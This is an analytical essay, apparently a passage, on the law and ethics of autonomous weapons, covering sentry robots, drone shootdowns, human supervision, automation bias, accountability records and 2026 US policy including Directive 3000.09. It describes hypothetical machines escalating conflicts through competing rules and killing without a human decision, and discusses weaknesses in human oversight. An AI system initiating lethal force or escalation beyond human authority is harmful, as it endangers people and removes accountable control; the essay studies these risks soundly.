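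The trade-off gets much worse if half of the harmless drivers who missed the first warning can't respond to the second. Then only 23% of the remaining drivers are attackers, and the army kills more than three harmless drivers for every robot it saves. An army that values its robots at close to their purchase price should have them wait instead of firing.

Arkin's reasoning fits a cheap sentry robot well, but a commander with one very expensive machine, or one full of secret equipment, would be under strong pressure to let it fire early. Military planners use "attritability" for whether they can accept losing a machine in pursuit of a larger objective. Military sea drones cost anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Baker's *Caught in the Undertow* (2025).

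Attackers would also learn to exploit a robot that always waits to be shot at before firing. They could destroy one every night at little risk, and a gate with a broken robot may have no guard at all. Firing second works only if the robot survives the first shot. Even then, lethal force by a robot on guard duty would require a danger to somebody. A man who has just shot at a robot has a loaded gun and is willing to use it, so he may well be an imminent threat to anyone in range. If nobody is in range, he has only damaged a machine, and lethal force would not be justified.

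Waiting doesn't help when the attacker is threatening someone else. If a gunman aims at a driver in the queue, the robot can take the bullet instead only if it can get between them. Otherwise, it has the same few seconds to decide as a human guard would, and the same difficulty judging what the gunman intends.

An army can sometimes give its soldiers more time to respond by placing the robot well ahead of them. If a car travelling at 50 km/h rams a robot 200 metres in front of the soldiers it protects, they have about 14 seconds' warning. This gives them more time to find out whether the driver is attacking or just has bad brakes. Letting the car hit the robot gains them almost no time if the robot is beside them.

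### Killing a thief to save a robot

The property rules might let guards defend a robot almost as if it were a person. An armed robot carries arms and ammunition, and according to the U.S. Marine Corps, both can count as inherently dangerous property that guards may protect with deadly force.

Under the Marine Corps order, it seems a commander could classify an armed robot as inherently dangerous property, and guards could then kill a thief if nothing less would prevent the theft. The Corps doesn't mention robots in the order, so this is an inference from its wording. Concluding that the robot could fire the shot itself is a bigger step, because the order was written for personnel, who must train and qualify every year. The Corps would have to decide whether a machine could take their place.

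If it did allow this, arming a robot would give the robot something close to a right of self-defence. A thief who dragged away an unarmed camera robot would risk pepper spray. If the army had bolted a rifle to the same robot, the thief could be shot, and the army would have created the danger that justified the killing.

Applying the rule on sabotage literally produces an even odder result. A vandal who smashes the robot's cameras with a hammer is sabotaging dangerous property, so a program that simply matched "sabotage" with "deadly force" would shoot him, even though he is probably making the robot's gun less dangerous. A guard who understood the rule's purpose would not shoot him for that.

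Designers could remove much of the justification for using lethal force against a thief by making the gun lock itself when someone moves the robot without permission. The thief might still get the ammunition, but could not immediately use the gun. Designers would also need a lawyer to check the rule before they coded it. For its definition of inherently dangerous property, the Marine Corps mistakenly refers readers to a paragraph that defines critical infrastructure. A human reader would quickly spot the mistake, but software that followed the reference literally would test the robot against the definition of critical infrastructure, such as public utilities.

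### Unmanned craft at sea and in the air

Governments face a similar question when another country attacks an aircraft or boat with nobody on board. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, examined this question in the Naval Law Review (2021) and described several attacks on American craft. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, cite a later case, Iran's seizure of two US Navy sea drones in 2022.

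| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Iranian jets fired at a US Predator drone and missed | No known military response |
| December 2016 | China seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea | The United States protested and China returned it |
| June 2019 | Iran fired a missile at a US Reaper drone and missed by about a kilometre | No known military response at the time |
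| June 2019 | Iran shot down a US Global Hawk surveillance drone | The United States cancelled air strikes and reportedly used a cyber operation instead |
| 2022 | Iran seized two US Navy surface drones | Iran later released them |

The United Nations Charter generally bans countries from using force against each other, but preserves their right to self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force can give a country the right to defend itself.

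The Global Hawk that Iran shot down cost $176 million and had nobody aboard. The United States said it was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump reportedly called off retaliatory air strikes because of the people they might kill, and said the absence of a pilot "made a big, big difference". In January 2020, however, the United States told the UN Security Council that the shootdown was one of a series of armed attacks that justified its killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. A UN human rights expert called the description of the shootdown as an armed attack "questionable".

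Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson, two other lawyers whom Stamper cites, were also sceptical. They expected most observers to conclude that the shootdown alone justified only responses short of military force, partly because it could not have killed anyone. Similarly, in a war game with US military personnel, every team approved strikes when an enemy shot down an aircraft and its pilot was lost, but none did when the enemy shot down only a drone.

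In the Naval Law Review, Stamper concludes that destroying an unmanned craft can sometimes be an armed attack, because a navy's drone represents the state much as a crewed warship does. She relies mainly on the requirement of necessity to prevent an overreaction. She argues that a government should consider protests, economic pressure or a cyber operation before using force, and that its case for force is strongest if losing the craft would ruin a mission or endanger national security. She sees much less risk in shooting down a missile headed for a drone, because doing so may destroy only the missile.

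Trump also said that the expected deaths from the air strikes would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Stamper objects that a government should measure its response against the continuing threat, not the attack that has already happened. Her legal point is sound, but Trump may still have reached the right result. As she acknowledges, Iran did not appear to be about to attack again. If it wasn't, the strikes would have killed people to punish Iran for destroying a machine.

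A government usually has more time to respond to a seizure than to a missile, and the other side can give the craft back, as China and Iran did. Killing people to prevent a seizure is therefore harder to justify, unless the captors could quickly learn something dangerous from the craft. Under US policy, government drones at sea have sovereign immunity, so other countries may not search or seize them. But Fletcher and colleagues explain that lawyers disagree about whether a craft with no crew is a ship or vessel. A country that says it is neither can argue that the law of the sea doesn't protect it. If that argument fails, the seizure is unlawful, but that alone would not permit lethal force in reply.

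*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) summarises the war ethicist Heather Roff's argument that when an aggressor's first strike hits autonomous weapons, the defender suffers little more than property damage, which cannot justify a lethal response. Phillips replies that the defender is still protecting its territory. That is a good answer if an invading army destroys robots at the border, but it doesn't apply to a drone over international waters, which is where the United States said the Global Hawk was.

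### When a machine expects an attack

In 2019 people had time to change their minds about the air strikes, but a machine that judges hostile intent for itself could start a clash before any government knew about it. Leys introduces this danger in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* with the case of the Soviet submarine B-59. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45 °C, and the sailors believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine had nuclear torpedoes and the authority to use them without direct permission from Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to their use because he believed the Americans were not attacking.

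Heat and fear would not have affected a machine in Arkhipov's place, but it would still have detected explosions near the hull and had no way to ask for instructions. To hold fire, it would have needed either a rule against using nuclear weapons in that situation or the ability to recognize that the explosions might be a signal from the Americans.

Lawyers disagree about whether a country may ever strike before an attack has happened. Leys assumes that it sometimes may, under the *Caroline* standard, which comes from an 1842 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster. The standard requires that the need to respond be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no other choice and no time to deliberate.

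An unmanned craft on its own would rarely meet that standard, because it can usually wait to be hit. Stamper reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the expected harm is irreparable, which the loss of one machine seldom is. The answer could be different for a drone protecting a crewed ship, since an attack on the drone may begin an attack on the crew.

Leys discusses several ways autonomous weapons could make a crisis worse, including false alarms, deliberate tricks and competing algorithms. The danger from competing algorithms is easy to miss if each country tests only its own machines. Suppose two countries patrol a strait with armed drone boats. Country A programs its boats to aim their weapons radar at any craft that does the same to them. Country B programs its boats to treat a weapons radar aimed at them from within two kilometres as hostile intent and fire. If one of B's boats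 accidentally points its radar at one of A's within that range, A's boat aims back and B's boat fires, perhaps before either supervisor has read an alert.

A rule that made both boats wait for an actual shot would have prevented this exchange. Arkin's argument is at its strongest here, because waiting puts only machines at risk. Leys also considers swarms that could absorb a first blow. A country with 100 cheap boats could lose five and still reply with the other 95, so it would have less reason to strike first. With the right rules, Leys argues, autonomous weapons could help countries obey the law on starting wars and avoid unintended escalation. (US policy on autonomous weapons also makes separate provision for systems that defend unmanned vehicles.)

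Paul Scharre, quoted by Leys, expects governments that normally avoid autonomous weapons to be more willing to use them in a crisis, to keep their own soldiers out of danger. He warns that even a robot that fires only in self-defence could fire when people wished it hadn't, and that tensions would be hard to reduce if it killed another country's citizens. Baker expects gaps in maritime law to make such escalation harder to predict, but she doesn't test this hypothesis.

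Roff also fears that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race and make wars easier to start. Phillips is less worried, partly because he expects large, stable democracies to develop them under close oversight. But China and Russia have already deployed military sea drones, so his expectation is not very reassuring.

Phillips is more concerned about who has the authority to begin a war. In traditional just war theory, that decision belongs to a state or another political community. When a machine starts the fighting without a human decision, it is unclear whether anyone with that authority has made the choice. A government could reply that it made the choice when it approved the machine's rules. But a minister who let a drone boat fire at any weapons radar within two kilometres may only have meant to protect the boat, and might have preferred losing it to starting a war.

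## Must a human decide each use of lethal force?

Before an autonomous weapon kills someone, engineers have set its thresholds and a commander has chosen where and when to switch it on. People disagree about whether those decisions are enough, or whether a person must also judge the particular case before the weapon fires.

### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, made the fullest case for human judgement. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asked separately whether machines can choose targets properly and whether they should. On the first question, he conceded that soldiers often break the laws of war and that machines feel no fear or desire for revenge, and he expected machines to meet the legal rules in more and more situations. But he argued that a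 machine with no human control over its decisions should not kill people even if it hit only lawful targets.

One of his reasons is that killing is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether it is necessary in that particular case. He compares autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty. A legislature that requires death for everyone who meets certain criteria has decided on those deaths in the abstract, and many lawyers think this violates the right to life. A programmer who writes the criteria for an autonomous weapon does something similar.

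Another reason to have a human decide is that a human can show mercy. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although the law allowed him to shoot it down and doing so would have qualified him for a medal. A machine that used force whenever the law allowed it would have shot the bomber down.

Heyns's third reason is that a machine reduces a person to data and has no humanity to which the person can appeal. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that it would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, because dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from existing law, arguing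 that the rules of war already imply a duty of human judgement that nobody may delegate to a machine.

Human rage weakens the argument about mercy. A machine cannot spare an enemy out of pity, but it also cannot massacre villagers out of rage, and nobody knows which of these soldiers do more often. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise dignity. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and those people cannot appeal to anyone either. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

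Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not before every shot. An artillery commander who has studied the target meets that requirement. So does a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area that contains only enemy troops, which Heyns accepts as a form of human control. This weakens his comparison with the death penalty, because the commander hasn't considered any of those soldiers individually.

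### The argument from results

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), writing from the US Naval War College, defended autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*. They pointed out that no such weapon operates entirely without human involvement, because someone programs it and someone decides to use it in a particular place. They accepted that existing law would prohibit some designs and restrict others, but they opposed a general ban, partly because it could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians.

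Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human crew attacking an arms depot would kill ten civilians on average and a machine would kill four. An army that insisted on the human crew would be accepting six more deaths so that humans made the decision. Heyns replies that the right to life protects a dignified life, so saving more lives does not settle the question. This reply is weak because the six additional people killed would lose the dignified life that the right is meant to protect.

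The argument from results depends on real results, and an average can hide differences between groups. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20% in one system and 34% in the other two. A weapon could likewise make fewer mistakes overall while making more about one group. An army that justified a weapon by its results would have to publish them separately for each group it was likely to meet.

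Schmitt and Thurnher also gave practical reasons to expect armies to remove the human. By one estimate, it took at least 55 people to operate a single Predator drone. Enemies can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and future battles may move too fast for people to follow. These are good reasons to predict that armies will want autonomous weapons, but they don't show that a machine's decisions would be acceptable.

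*Out of the Loop* and Heyns therefore disagree less than the labels suggest. Both allow a commander who has already made the important judgements to use an autonomous weapon. They disagree about a machine that must pick out one person among others and determine for itself that this person may be killed.

### Why policing is different

Heyns thought the objections were stronger in policing than in war. In *A drone is not a cop* (University of Pretoria, 2014), he argued that even a remotely controlled armed drone can hardly do a police officer's job, which includes helping people and using the minimum force each case requires. That requirement covers less-lethal force too, so the objection also applies to a robot that only sprays people. He also pointed out that a government has different obligations to people under its protection than to its enemies in war.

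Amnesty International (2024) bases a related argument on the UN's policing standards, which rely on officers to persuade, negotiate and calm people down. Human Rights Watch warns that a person who doesn't know how to respond to an armed robot may show fear, which the robot could misread as a threat.

The policing argument is stronger than the general argument from dignity, because it works even for someone who cares only about results. A commander at war can decide in advance to attack enemy tanks, because any enemy tank is a target, but nobody can know beforehand that a particular visitor to a gate must die. The man with the knife in the Marine Corps' example gives the guard no reason to shoot until he charges, and even then the guard must judge whether less force would stop him. A commander could order a robot to shoot anyone who charges with a knife, but the robot would still have to judge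 alone whether less force would be enough.

Requiring a human decision can also leave people unprotected. If a gunman starts shooting people in a queue and the robot's operator does not respond, Heyns's rule would forbid the robot to shoot the gunman, even as he continued firing. An army could reduce this risk by having more operators, or by letting the robot drive between the gunman and the queue without permission, but it could not eliminate it.

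### When human involvement matters in war

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that people pay too much attention to the last moments of a strike. In his view a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to spell out what they must do before they activate it, under four headings:

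- **Certification:** trained and certified operators help plan the mission.
- **Authority:** written orders specify which commanders may release which weapons, with more senior approval for the most controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** planners limit the area, the time and the types of target.
- **Accountability:** units report and investigate unintended attacks, and share what they learn.

Deveraux tests this framework on three kinds of mission, one of which is hunting for important targets. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s could fly towards a ship beyond the horizon, search for it by radar and attack without further instructions, though the Navy never used it against an enemy. Deveraux imagines a future mission in which cheap drones search enemy territory for air-defence radars, rocket launchers and command posts. Planners would confine them to suspected enemy areas,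 and drones that found nothing would return or destroy themselves.

Radars are relatively easy to identify by their signals. Command posts are harder, and Deveraux suggests searching for tents that give off a lot of radio emissions. A field hospital or a relief agency's camp might fit that description too, so the planners would have to know there was none in the search area. Deveraux acknowledges that many strikes would probably go unobserved, which would make mistakes hard to discover.

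The second mission is protection. Missile defences such as Patriot may leave a person only seconds to intervene, and Deveraux doubts that supervision means much in that time. He thinks the decisions that matter come earlier, when people position the system, set its limits and switch it on. He also imagines small drones that fly above a unit and ram enemy drones. An operator would supervise them with a tablet, but the commander could end supervision if the enemy was about to overrun the unit. A mistake would often destroy only a machine. But the drones would also obstruct enemy air support, so they might encounter crewed aircraft, and he accepts that telling friend from foe could be difficult.

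The third mission is denying the enemy a piece of ground, traditionally with mines. During the Cold War the United States had a seabed mine, CAPTOR, that listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one, but ignored surface ships. Deveraux describes a modern equivalent, an "aerial minefield" of drones circling over a road. A commander could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic through, and it would leave fewer explosives behind than mines do.

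He gives two versions of its targeting rules. One limits the drones to armoured or tracked vehicles, which few civilians drive. The other, for an enemy supply route, might allow them to attack any group of three or more vehicles. That rule would also cover an aid convoy or a family fleeing in three cars. It is hard to reconcile with a restriction he considers elsewhere, which would stop autonomous weapons from attacking wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones.

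The claim that a human is always in the loop is true of every weapon, including landmines, since somebody decided where to bury each one that later killed a child. The useful part of Deveraux's framework is its restrictions, which work best when the target is distinctive and the area contains few civilians. The missions he describes are all wartime attacks on equipment, and none involves judging a person by their behaviour, so the framework offers little guidance for a robot guarding a gate.

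### What the dog rules would require of a robot

The U.S. Marine Corps treats a military working dog as a weapon, although the dog cannot understand the law. An armed robot would have trouble meeting most of the conditions for releasing such a dog.

| Condition for releasing the dog | What a robot would need | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The dog will stop on command | A stop signal that works despite jamming, and a check between shots | A dog can let go, but nobody can recall a bullet |
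| The dog has identified the same target as the handler | A person who picks the target, and a display of what the robot is tracking | With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody has picked a target |
| The handler warns bystanders to stop moving | A loudspeaker and the right languages | A bystander who stands still can still be in the line of fire |
| The handler calls the dog off when the suspect stops or surrenders | An operator who watches throughout, or software that recognises surrender | A handler is on the scene, while a remote operator sees only what the camera shows |
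| A suspect is in sight | A ban on searching for people to attack | Some autonomous weapons exist to find targets nobody has seen |
| No children are present, except as a last resort short of a firearm | Software that detects children | The exception is for avoiding gunfire, so it can't excuse a robot that shoots |
| The dog is not released into a crowd | Software that detects a crowd | A robot can shoot into a crowd from outside it |

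The condition about the target is the most important, because it means a person must decide on each attack. The dog finds its own way to the suspect and bites without further instructions, much like a fire-and-forget missile. The precedent therefore supports only a robot that carries out a human's decision to attack. The rule about crowds has a counterpart in human rights law. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Human Rights Committee has said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

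The dog rules also weaken part of the dignity argument. Heyns objects that machines have no morality and do not understand the value of life, but a dog doesn't understand it either. If police can use a dog without denying the suspect's dignity, that must be because the handler decides. The Marine Corps also classes dogs as less-lethal weapons, so a robot with a gun should face stricter conditions than a dog.

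A handler normally has one dog and watches it. An army could give one operator a dozen robots.

### Twelve seconds at the gate

Suppose a robot detects a car 200 metres from a group of soldiers. At 60 km/h, the car would reach them in 12 seconds, and the robot must fire before the car is within 50 metres of them for the shots to be of any use. The times below are invented but fairly generous to the machine.

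| Step | Time | Car's distance from the soldiers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the car and classifies it as a possible threat | 2 s | 167 m |
| The operator notices the alert and looks at the right screen | 2 s | 133 m |
| The operator judges what is happening | 4.5 s | 58 m |
| The operator's command reaches the robot and it fires | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| The car covers the remaining distance | 3 s | 0 m |

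The operator has 4.5 seconds to judge whether the driver is an attacker. If the robot also gives a warning, a harmless driver may need two or three seconds to react and visibly slow down, so the operator would spend much of the 4.5 seconds waiting to see how the driver responds.

Now suppose the operator supervises several robots, and cars approach them at the same moment. The operator must assess all the cars in the 6.5 seconds between the alerts and the last chance to decide, and each change of screen takes two seconds.

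| Simultaneous alerts | Time to judge each car |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 s |
| 2 | 1.25 s |
| 3 | 0.2 s |
| 4 | None |

Such coincidences need not be rare. If each robot raises an alert at random about once every ten minutes, about 6% of alerts will come within 6.5 seconds of another with four robots, and about 18% with ten. An attacker who knew how many robots each operator had could send several cars at once.

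The designer also has to decide what the robot does if the operator doesn't answer in time. If it fires, the operator only has a veto, and a distracted operator may let it kill somebody by mistake. If it holds fire, the attacker may get through. Most of this problem is avoidable on a road. Detecting the car at 400 metres would add 12 seconds, and a row of rising posts could stop it without anyone having to decide whether to kill the driver.

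### Why more time may not be enough

The American Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, but still accepted the computer's wrong classification. Deveraux treats such automation bias as a serious weakness in human supervision, but he doesn't test it.

Experiments suggest he is right to worry. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether images showed enemies or civilians and whether to attack. A robot then gave an assessment, which was in fact random. When its assessment differed from theirs, people usually changed their minds, and their decisions became much less accurate. The participants weren't trained operators, and the images were deliberately hard to judge. But operators mostly need to supervise the hard cases, because the machine can handle the easy ones.

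People can also be too quick to assume that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the computer failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than participants who had no computer. An operator at a gate who looks up only when an alert sounds would not protect against a threat that the robot had missed.

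Training may help operators avoid over-relying on AI, but a short introductory course could make the problem worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a bit more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

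The wording of the alert probably matters too. In Taylor's police simulation, officers were much more likely to shoot a man holding a phone if a dispatcher had mentioned a gun. An alert that reads "hostile vehicle" could have a similar effect on an operator. A more cautious design would report only what the sensors measured, for example that the car is travelling at 60 km/h and has not slowed after one warning.

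An army could test whether operators really check a weapon system's alerts by disconnecting the guns and secretly mixing in some alerts it knows are false. An operator who approves most of the false alerts is adding little supervision. The approval rate for the system's own alerts can't show this, because an operator might approve 99% of them simply because the system is right 99% of the time.

### Who is responsible for a wrongful death?

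In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if a highly autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and could not have predicted everything it would do. The commander did not choose the victim. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

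The argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. *Robots and Respect* describes a range of definitions, from a machine that does something significant without direct supervision to a moral agent with free will. Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest for machines near the second definition. A sentry gun is much closer to the first, and its commander can learn from tests how often it makes mistakes.

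Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply with the doctrine of command responsibility. Under international criminal law, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit a robot well, because a robot is not a person and cannot commit a crime. But prosecutors may not need the doctrine. If a commander knowingly placed a robot that could not recognise surrender where enemy soldiers were likely to surrender, the commander's own decision would be reckless.

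The case is harder when everyone was careful. If a robot passes 100,000 realistic tests without a mistake and then kills a man carrying a folded pushchair, a court would probably convict no one, because no one was reckless. The same is true of many honest mistakes by soldiers. The American investigators who examined Nicola Calipari's death recommended no discipline, but they could ask what the gunner had seen and whether his reaction was reasonable. After a robot's mistake, investigators would have to examine the decisions of everyone who designed, tested, approved and positioned the robot, and Heyns warns that spreading responsibility so widely would in effect leave no one responsible.

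An army could narrow this gap by requiring one named officer to approve each robot's settings and location in writing. Deveraux proposes routine investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation. These would help prevent future accidents, and a government could compensate victims' families without finding anyone guilty. Investigations and compensation would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, which wants individuals held accountable for serious violations and fears that opaque software will make this impossible.

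### What the robot would have to record

U.S. Marine Corps police and security personnel must file a report called a Statement of Force after every use of force. They must also file one after drawing a pistol, pointing a gun, or loading a round into a weapon they normally carry with an empty chamber.

Some sentry guns carry their cameras on the same mount as the weapon, so the robot has to point its gun at a person to view them. If the rule on pointing applied to these robots, one at a busy gate could generate thousands of reports a day, and nobody would read them. Mounting the cameras separately would solve this and would also avoid aiming a gun at visitors.

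For each incident, investigators would need at least:

- the original video, sound and radar data, including the minutes before the alert
- what the software concluded at each moment, and how certain it was
- every warning, with the person's response
- what the operator saw, what the operator did, and how long it took
- the software version and the threshold for firing, with the name of the officer who approved them

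This record would be better than a guard's memory for some things, such as how fast the car was going and whether the warning came before the shot. But a guard can explain why he thought the man was reaching for a weapon. A log may show only that the estimated probability of an attack rose from 0.41 to 0.93 in half a second, without showing why. Deveraux expects that full explanations may be impossible for some systems and that the Pentagon may have to rely more on audits after the event. Auditors could replay the recording with the object in the man's hand edited out and see whether the estimate still rose.

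The robot should send its log to a separate computer as events happen, because the only copy could be destroyed in an explosion or stolen. Someone outside the unit should hold the second copy, because a unit that controlled the only log could lose evidence, as happened after Calipari's death, when soldiers cleared the scene before anyone had recorded it.

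## What do military policy and treaty talks now allow?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so governments decide for themselves how to apply the general law of armed conflict to them. The US Department of Defense issued its main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, even one that chooses which people to kill, but it sets requirements for design and testing. Senior officials must also approve any autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories.

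Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the 2023 revision did not radically change the original. FAS, a group of American scientists, recorded in 2012 that the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by a "human operator". The new definition drops the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so software still cannot fill that role.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

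The directive requires designers to build weapons that "allow" commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about the use of force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", and a design can allow for judgment that nobody then exercises. A separate provision requires the people who use the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement (ROE).

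Other, more concrete rules require tests to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.

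The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and adds that this does not mean never attacking. That is sensible for a missile defence, which has to fire to protect anyone. But the department gives no figure, and someone designing a system for a checkpoint, where almost every driver is harmless, would need to know above all how many mistaken shootings are acceptable.

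### Which weapons escape senior review?

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before troops receive them. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve giving the weapons to troops. The officials check, among other things, the weapon's design, its test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review.

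A substantial change to the software, the targets or the intended surroundings can require a new approval. For example, an army with permission to use a gun turret on an empty stretch of front might need a new approval before moving it to a town.

The department exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

| Exempt weapon | May it target people? | Type of force | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
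| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | Lethal or non-lethal | An operator selects each target or specific group, and the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Defence of bases, vehicles or ships with people in them | No, only objects | No limit stated | An operator supervises, and the attack is urgent or on a large scale |
| Defence of unmanned vehicles or vessels on operations | No, only objects | No limit stated | An operator supervises |
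| Weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No, only objects | Non-lethal and non-kinetic | The weapon complies with the policy on non-lethal weapons |

A sentry robot that selects people to shoot therefore needs senior approval. So does one that selects people to hit with a less-lethal spray, because no exemption for autonomous weapons covers less-lethal force against people. If an operator selects every person, the robot is semi-autonomous and exempt, even if it kills them. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode is not exempt. The Super aEgis II, the South Korean gun with a password mode and a fully automatic mode, would need review even if its owner never used the automatic mode.

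An exemption limited to objects can still cover a weapon that kills people. The directive refers to "materiel" targets, a term it leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary to define. A crewed aircraft or a lorry would presumably count. The Patriot batteries that killed three airmen in 2003 were defending against aircraft that their computers had misclassified as missiles.

Oddly, the exemption for defending unmanned craft has looser conditions than the one for defending people. When people are aboard or on the base, the weapon must be intercepting an urgent or large-scale attack. The department sets no such condition for a weapon that defends a drone boat, although losing a drone boat is much less serious than losing people. Designers could therefore build a supervised gun for that boat without senior approval, and it might fire at an approaching speedboat with a crew. The law would still forbid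 many such shots.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing and legal review. The department also expects officials to document why a weapon is exempt. When there is an urgent military need, one of the senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often any of this happens because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives a partial view of the department's practices. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's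 requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and reviewers must confirm that a monitoring scheme is in place before the weapons are fielded. The projects the GAO surveyed included surveillance and decision tools, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't prove that any weapon broke the directive. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, which makes careful compliance less likely.

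### What changed in the United States in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account. The doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and future wars that may move fast enough to require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are a forecast and do not approve a particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any.

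Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Taken literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets approved weapons select their own targets. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, and a statement to a reporter does not bind commanders. The statement is also hard to reconcile with ship defences that fire automatically, unless the department does not count their software as AI or each shot as a critical decision. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the newest AI models inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

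The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the contract allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, AP reported.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but also to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition if a person supervised it without approving each attack.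 The memorandum doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the four exemptions.

The Pentagon either missed the deadline or did not publish the new version. None had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), and none seems to have come out by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the public policy.

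Congress may write some of that policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation.
- A fail-safe must allow manual control.
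- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No autonomous system or AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement. Its rule on supervision could be stricter than Directive 3000.09, depending on how courts and officials read it. For example, under the directive, officials can approve a drone that searches for targets beyond radio contact, where nobody can supervise it. The rule on records would help investigators after a wrongful death.

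At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check the weapons, and the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress still appeared to be working on the final bill in early December, so the committee's rules were not yet law.

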